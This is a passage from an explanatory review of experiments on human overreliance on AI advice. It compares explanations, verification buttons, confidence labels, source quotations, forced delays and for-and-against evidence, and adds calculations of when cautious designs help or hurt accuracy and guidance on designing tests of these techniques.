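Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort, so they predict that people will check more when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time.

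In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The table shows how much the highlighted path reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. If an interval includes zero, there may have been no reduction.

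| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25 squares) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50 squares) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The path clearly reduced overreliance on hard mazes. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, it also made people more accurate on them. The evidence that it helps only on hard mazes is weaker, since the intervals overlap a good deal. There was also little overreliance to prevent on easy mazes, because the researchers kept only those that everyone in a pilot test had solved without help.

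The second experiment added 170 people who saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. They overrelied more than people who saw the line, on both medium and hard mazes. An unplanned analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all. The directions contained the same information as the line, but following them took much more work.

A third experiment made mistakes even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, and each saw only about three wrong suggestions. The blue line was also more of an alarm than an explanation. A program can draw it only after detecting the mistake, and a program that can do that could usually avoid giving the wrong answer.

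To test how the reward for being right affects overreliance, the researchers paid 114 people one cent per correct hard maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. People overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between full pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with its explanation as well. They gave up about two cents more per maze for an explanation that highlighted the path than for one that gave written directions.

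These results support the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, but chatbots rarely make checking as easy as it was in these mazes. Every wrong path had a visible fault, whereas the defence of Los Angeles contains no false statement. A chatbot's prose is also more like the written directions than the line. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few explanation methods that make checking much less work than doing the task, and suggests they may need to build some.

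### Will people press a button to check?

Another way to reduce the effort of checking is to put a checking tool in the chatbot. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people, who each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

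The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and which of four checking options it came with:

- no way to check the answer;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that people had to click before they could continue;
- the same kind of button, which people could ignore.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news article (McVerry, 2026), reports that people found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. A warning icon alone wasn't enough to reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did so.

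People who choose to check may already have doubted the ginger claim, or may know more about medicine than people who don't check. If so, they would have trusted the answer less even without the button, and comparing them with people who ignored the button would exaggerate its effect.

The group that had to click avoids this problem. Chance determined who was in it, so comparing the whole group with people who had no button gives a fair estimate of what clicking does. The voluntary group can also provide a fair estimate if the comparison includes everyone who had the button, whether or not they used it. If an unused button has no effect, then

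$$\text{effect on people who click}=\frac{\text{average trust with button}-\text{average trust without button}}{\text{share who click}}$$

Suppose average trust is 4.0 without the button and 3.6 with it, and half the people click. The button would then have lowered trust by 0.4 on average and by 0.8 among those who clicked. McVerry's summary doesn't separate people who had to click from people who chose to, so it can't show how much of the difference in the voluntary group came from checking.

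The experiment also can't show whether the buttons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or just made them more suspicious, because the assistant gave only misinformation.

### Do confidence and source labels help?

A label takes even less effort to use than a button. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, a block's acceleration, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. One multiplied the force on the block by its mass instead of dividing.

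Some people saw no label. Others saw source icons, or a high or low confidence rating shown as a short label, a chat bubble, a percentage, or cautious or confident wording alongside source icons. The confidence ratings were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so a wrong answer was as likely to be rated high as low.

People who saw a confidence rating scored right answers 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and wrong answers 3.62. They also scored answers labeled high confidence 3.77 and answers labeled low confidence 3.62. A meaningless rating therefore affected people's judgment about as much as whether the answer was right. The low rating reduced perceived accuracy by similar amounts for right and wrong answers.

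The form of the label made little difference. People initially trusted answers with a short confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage, but no two forms differed significantly in perceived accuracy. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the labels no longer affected their trust. Trust then depended overwhelmingly on correctness and was nearly two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

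That disappearance doesn't show that labels are useless, because someone who knows the answer is wrong no longer needs a label to judge it. Chatbot users usually have to judge an answer before they find out whether it is right. The experiment also measured opinions of a static screenshot. Participants couldn't open a source and never had to accept or reject the answer, so the results don't show whether a label would prompt people to check.

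Confidence ratings could even discourage checking. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a rating of 85% to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

People also lost more trust in the chatbot when it gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious ratings may therefore be preferable. But low ratings made right answers seem less accurate too, so a chatbot that was always cautious could lead people to reject good answers.

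### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Warren and colleagues conducted a separate survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they sometimes checked its answers, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and looking at the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common.

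People may check less than they say they do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a link. Using a link to check an answer means leaving the chat, finding the relevant passage and working out whether it supports the answer. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she probably wouldn't do that extra work if she were in a rush.

The interviewees wanted the chatbot to connect each claim to its source and quote the passage it relied on. They generally preferred a panel that opened within the chat to a pop-up. These designs would remove most of the searching, and a short quotation can be enough to settle a factual question. In Fok and Weld's example, a sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm verifies an answer about his birthplace by itself.

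Some evidence suggests that such designs help. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people fact-checking a claim engaged more with evidence when they could open it within the page. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, selected quotations helped people judge difficult sentences, though the benefit faded with practice.

Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer would also show readers where to look. One interviewee suggested bolding the parts that needed checking. But Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance and also made people reject more correct answers. A highlight draws attention to a claim without providing evidence about it, so readers who don't check the claim may treat the highlight as a warning.

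Quotations can also mislead, because the chatbot selects which passage to show and a genuine quotation may not answer the question. For example, GPT-3.5 cited the first English record of a saying as its origin. Several interviewees had also come across links to pages that were fake or didn't exist. Even a genuine quotation helps only if the reader considers whether it supports the whole claim.

### Making people think before they see the answer

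If people skip even an easy check, a designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Medical versions include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- people saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it;
- people made their own choice first and could then revise it;
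- people waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants did so. The middle column can be roughly calculated from the other two and the AI's accuracy.

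| Help | All meals | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 72% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 67% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. Overall accuracy barely changed, because accuracy fell by about five percentage points on the meals the AI got right, which were three times as common. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

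People could have noticed these mistakes by comparing the photograph with the explanation, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Only 8% found the right ingredient without forcing, which suggests that being able to check an answer isn't enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the explanation, which fits their theory, that checking the AI's work on a meal takes about as much effort as judging the meal oneself, so people have little reason to do it.

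The forcing designs that helped participants most were also the ones they liked and trusted least, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them. Someone who asks a chatbot dozens of questions a day might also learn to sit through a 30-second wait without thinking about the answer.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still centres on the AI's recommendation. Delaying the recommendation may make people think, but the explanation they eventually see covers only the option the AI chose, so it gives them little help comparing that option with the others.

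Miller proposes that the system should instead help people test their own hypotheses, by giving evidence for and against each one without recommending any. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, could ask which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, then ask the same about heart failure. The doctor would weigh the evidence and decide. This differs from asking a chatbot to argue for and against its own answer, which focuses attention on that answer from the start.

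Tian and colleagues tested parts of this idea on house prices, and Si and colleagues on fact-checking, with mixed results. People judged house prices more accurately when shown evidence for every price band than when working alone, but they judged claims less accurately overall when shown arguments for both sides than when shown ChatGPT's verdict and reasons.

Participants in both experiments saw all the evidence at once, whereas Miller's proposal would let people decide which hypotheses to investigate. That could keep them more involved, but they would have to think of the right hypothesis themselves. A doctor who never considers heart failure won't ask for evidence about it, even if an AI that recommends diagnoses would have suggested it.

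## Which technique works best, and when does it cost more than it saves?

No experiment has compared all of these techniques, so this comparison draws on studies with different tasks, models and control groups. In the table, an arrow runs from the control group's figure to the figure with the technique. For-and-against explanations and contrasts were compared with a one-sided explanation, and sources were compared with the answer alone. Where for-and-against explanations have two figures, the first comes from Palod and colleagues and the second from Si and colleagues. An empty cell means that no study reported here measured the effect.

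| Technique | What it changes | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Extra time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique and revision | The answer | From +18 points on logic puzzles to −5 across three general tests | | | Two more model replies | Many models; results vary by task |
| Critique shown to the reader | What the reader sees | Unchanged | | | One more reply, plus reading | Good on finding faults with trained critics |
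| For-and-against explanation | What the reader sees | Unchanged | 58% → 47%; 65% → 44% | 74% → 68%; 87% → 73% | About twice as much to read | Two small experiments |
| Contrast with one alternative | The answer or what the reader sees | +5 to +11 points for GPT-2 XL | 58% → 58% | | | One large experiment with readers |
| Background first | The answer or what the reader sees | +0.3 to +1.6 points for GPT-4 over step-by-step reasoning | Fell | | One more reply | One experiment with readers |
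| Verification prompt, draft hidden | The answer | Supported facts in biographies: 56% → 71% | | | Several more replies | Good for factual lists and biographies, on an older model |
| Links to sources | What the reader sees | Unchanged | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | About 30 seconds when the answer was wrong | One preregistered experiment |
| Waiting, or deciding before seeing the answer | When the reader sees the answer | Unchanged | Fell | Fell slightly | 30 seconds in one version | One experiment |

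Most of the gaps exist because researchers who tested self-critique and verification prompts scored the model's answers without showing them to readers. The table also has no row for wording that matches the model's confidence, because Steyvers and colleagues measured how this wording changed readers' confidence but not which answers they accepted.

Verification prompts that hide the draft have the most consistent record of improving the answer itself, preferably with an outside source for the checks. Sources seem to help the reader most. They are the only technique in the table known to have made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. For-and-against explanations and enforced waiting made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

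### Several kinds of help, tested side by side

Studies that test several kinds of help on the same task avoid some of these problems. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies. In the first, 27 people did visual puzzles in which they chose a panel to complete a pattern. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

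The second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it, or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people working alone, but did not differ significantly from one another.

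When the AI was wrong, people given explanations found the right answer in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people given probabilities. The gap is large, but the test across all four groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The AI answers also came from different systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explanation group and DCNet, a neural network, for the probability group. The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group to get six right AI answers and four wrong ones, so one group may have seen more tempting mistakes.

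Written explanations did best in the third experiment, in which 80 people saw questions from the law school admission test with answers from ChatGPT-5. The answers were again right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Right answer found when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
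| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Readers given ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate than those given any other kind of help, and they were the only group more accurate than the AI. However, the prompt told ChatGPT to comment on every answer option, so its explanations may have let readers compare the options, unlike ordinary one-sided explanations. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for the differences in accuracy and in recovery from the AI's mistakes, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

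An earlier version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI but don't improve their performance, and sometimes worsen it. The first experiment supports the claim about confidence, but the results on the law school questions are hard to reconcile with a general warning against explanations. The revised version concludes only that no kind of help is best for every task.

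Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested simpler changes to an AI's advice. Their 400 participants each answered two hard law school questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first on their own and again after seeing advice written by GPT-4o. One group saw the ordinary advice with its explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the words GPT-4o had given low probability highlighted in red and pink. A fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

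The next table gives the results for the law school questions, where the advice was right half the time. It covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The ratio is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed, so 1 means they followed both equally often.

| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Ratio | Time spent on the advice |
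|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 66% | 1.17 | – |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 1.62 | About the same |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% | 1.35 | Longer |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 58% | 1.54 | Longest |

Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer, a single static sentence, significantly improved the ratio (p = .04). That result could easily be chance, because Bo and colleagues compared the ratio twelve times across the two tasks. They also expect people who see the same disclaimer every day to stop noticing it.

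In the jar task, no change to the advice significantly improved the ratio. Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the question. It also reduced how often they followed the advice, from 85% to 57% when it was wrong and from 91% to 67% when it was right, counting any movement towards the AI's number as following it. Some people may have skipped the last step of the calculation because they thought it wasn't worth the effort.

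The ratio favors people who are cautious about following advice. Someone who follows 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who follows 90% and 50% scores 1.8, despite using far more of the right advice.

On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer was the only change that seemed to improve what people did. This doesn't fit well with the 2026 review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

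In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where selected quotations had helped most, a wrong AI verdict did not significantly increase people's errors when it was shown alone. It did when it was shown with either a confidence score or reasoning, which were supposed to help people judge the verdict.

### Why the AI's accuracy matters

A technique that makes readers reject more of both right and wrong answers improves their accuracy when the AI is poor but reduces it when the AI is good. The next table calculates readers' accuracy from the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues measured, assuming that those rates stay the same however often the AI is right.

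| What the reader sees | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 70% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.1% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| Reasons for and against | 60.4% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% |
| Anything, and accepts every answer | 50.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Reasons for and against do better than a one-sided explanation at 50% and worse at 90%. The point where they cross depends on two quantities. Let $g$ be the accuracy a technique gains on the AI's wrong answers and $l$ the accuracy it loses on the right ones. The technique lowers overall accuracy once the AI is right more often than

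$$p^*=\frac{g}{g+l}$$

Here $g$ is 11.1 points and $l$ is 6.3, so the crossing is near 64%. Accepting every answer overtakes both explanations earlier, at about 62%.

The same calculation gives similar limits for other experiments.

| More cautious design | Compared with | Lowers accuracy if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against (Si and colleagues) | One-sided explanation | 60% of the time |
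| Reasons for and against (Palod and colleagues) | One-sided explanation | 64% |
| Probabilities, visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Written explanation | 72% |
| Sources without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Explanation without sources | 75% |
| Waiting or deciding first (Buçinca and colleagues) | Answer and explanation at once | 79% |

All five limits are below the accuracy most people would want from an AI they use regularly. A technique that improves both rates has no such limit. Links to sources improved both compared with the answer alone, and so did ChatGPT's explanations of the law school questions. But if their rates stayed the same, even people with those explanations would be right only 85% of the time with a 90%-accurate AI, so they would still do better to accept all its answers.

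The rates would probably change, because people who find that an AI is nearly always right are likely to question it less and accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) similarly found that people labeling cases missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of cases, and pooling more people's judgments did not reduce the misses. If people miss AI mistakes in the same way, the 58.0% and 46.9% rates of accepting wrong answers are both too low for a 90%-accurate AI.

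A more accurate model's remaining mistakes may also be subtler and harder for readers to spot, but the model might write better objections to them. The table therefore shows how much the AI's accuracy matters but doesn't predict how well anyone would do with a particular chatbot.

### How far do these results apply to current systems?

Kim and colleagues, Palod and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues all showed people equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is an efficient way to measure how often people accept each kind, but it makes every cautious technique look better than it would in most real use. A team choosing a technique for a system that is usually right should recalculate users' accuracy from the two acceptance rates and the system's error rate, rather than rely on the published figure.

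A system's accuracy can also vary widely with the type of question. A chatbot that is right about 95% of everyday questions may be right about half of the obscure ones, and a cautious technique could help with the obscure questions alone. Using it selectively requires a way to identify those questions. On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tried a rule that accepted the AI's answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next option's, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% when applied afterwards to the responses of the group that saw probabilities. It worked because DCNet's probabilities were informative. On the law school questions, ChatGPT often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong, so the gap between probabilities would have been a poor guide to which answers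 to accept.

Many of the models tested are old. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the main results for Chain-of-Verification come from Llama 65B. Gains from prompting have probably shrunk since then. Self-critique improved Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 1 to 1.5 points on the harder reasoning questions. Results about readers may stay valid longer, but they depend on the quality of the text people read. On the law school questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people far more than the expert-written ones from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

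Most participants were online workers with little at stake. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents, which averaged 7 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people check more when being right is worth more, so we might expect professionals to do better.

Two studies of experts suggest that knowledge and motivation aren't enough. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written answers about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations, while the other matched individual claims in the answer to claims in the papers, marking those the papers didn't support and those the answer had left out. The researchers trusted the AI significantly less with the detailed interface, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. They were short of time, and some found the interface cluttered. Editing is a crude measure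 of reliance, though, because removing one false claim may take fewer changes than rewriting a dull paragraph.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They rarely acted on the errors they caught. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. If 10 of 100 AI ratings were wrong, experts would object to about 13 ratings at these detection rates, and 9 of those objections would be mistaken.

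### When is it worth rejecting more right answers?

Accuracy gives equal weight to overreliance (accepting a wrong answer) and underreliance (rejecting a right one), but the two rarely do equal harm. A patient who accepts a wrong drug dose may be poisoned, while one who rejects a right dose may only have to phone a pharmacist. Bo and colleagues suggest that overreliance matters most in medicine and law, where errors do the most damage, and that underreliance may matter more as AI surpasses people's abilities.

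Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $k$ times as much as rejecting a right one. A more cautious technique is then worth using if

$$k>\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{l}{g}$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, giving reasons for and against is better than a one-sided explanation when $k$ is above about 5, using the rates from Palod and colleagues, or 6, using those from Si and colleagues. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the threshold from Palod and colleagues' rates rises to about 56, because there are far more right answers to reject for each wrong one.

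Explanations also stop being worthwhile if wrong answers are harmful enough, because the best policy is then to reject every answer and get the information elsewhere. At 90% accuracy, giving reasons for and against is better than accepting everything once $k$ passes about 5.5, but rejecting everything is better still once $k$ passes 13. The full reasoning trace did nearly as well at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it would be the better choice until $k$ reached about 9. For-and-against explanations are therefore the best of these options only when $k$ is between about 9 and 13. These limits are very uncertain because each group had only about 25 people, but $k$ for a drug dose is probably above all of them, so the patient should check every dose, however well the chatbot explains it.

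For every 100 answers from the 90%-accurate AI, showing the reader reasons for and against each answer would lead them to reject 1.1 more wrong answers and 5.7 more right ones than a one-sided explanation would. If the reader spends ten minutes looking things up after each rejection, each extra mistake caught takes about an hour, plus the time to read the objections. That time is worth spending to check a contract clause, but not a restaurant recommendation.

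### How should a team test a technique?

The team needs at least three groups: one that sees only the AI's answer, one that also sees the product's current explanation, and one that sees the new technique instead. Without the first group, a technique can look good just because it does less harm than the current explanation. Random assignment keeps more careful or knowledgeable people from ending up in the same group, as they do when users choose whether to click a button. Every group should see the same questions and the same answers from the same model, so that differences between groups can't arise because one model's mistakes are more convincing than another's.

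The answers should include the model's own mistakes at about the rate users encounter them. Planted errors are useful for checking whether people are paying attention, but they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The drawback of a realistic rate is that each person sees few mistakes, about two in 20 questions if the AI is 90% accurate.

This makes the number of participants important. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in acceptance of wrong answers from $w_1$ to $w_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

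$$n=\frac{7.84\,\bigl[w_1(1-w_1)+w_2(1-w_2)\bigr]}{(w_1-w_2)^2}$$

independent judgments of wrong answers. For the drop from 58.0% to 46.9%, that is about 314. If each person judges two wrong answers and the two judgments have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 190 people. Palod and colleagues had about 25, who judged four wrong answers each. A team that can't recruit enough people could show more wrong answers, but it should then randomly vary how common they are. That would also test whether acceptance rates stay fixed.

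*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, recommends measuring accuracy, calibration, time, workload and harmful overrides, where people reject good advice. The team should also measure how often people accept right and wrong answers. It should decide beforehand how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Otherwise, it can wait for the results and choose the weighting that favours the technique.

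A single session is also too short, because the benefit can fade with practice, as it did for the fact-checkers Jain and colleagues studied. A team testing a tool for daily use should repeat the comparison after several weeks, keeping people in their original groups.
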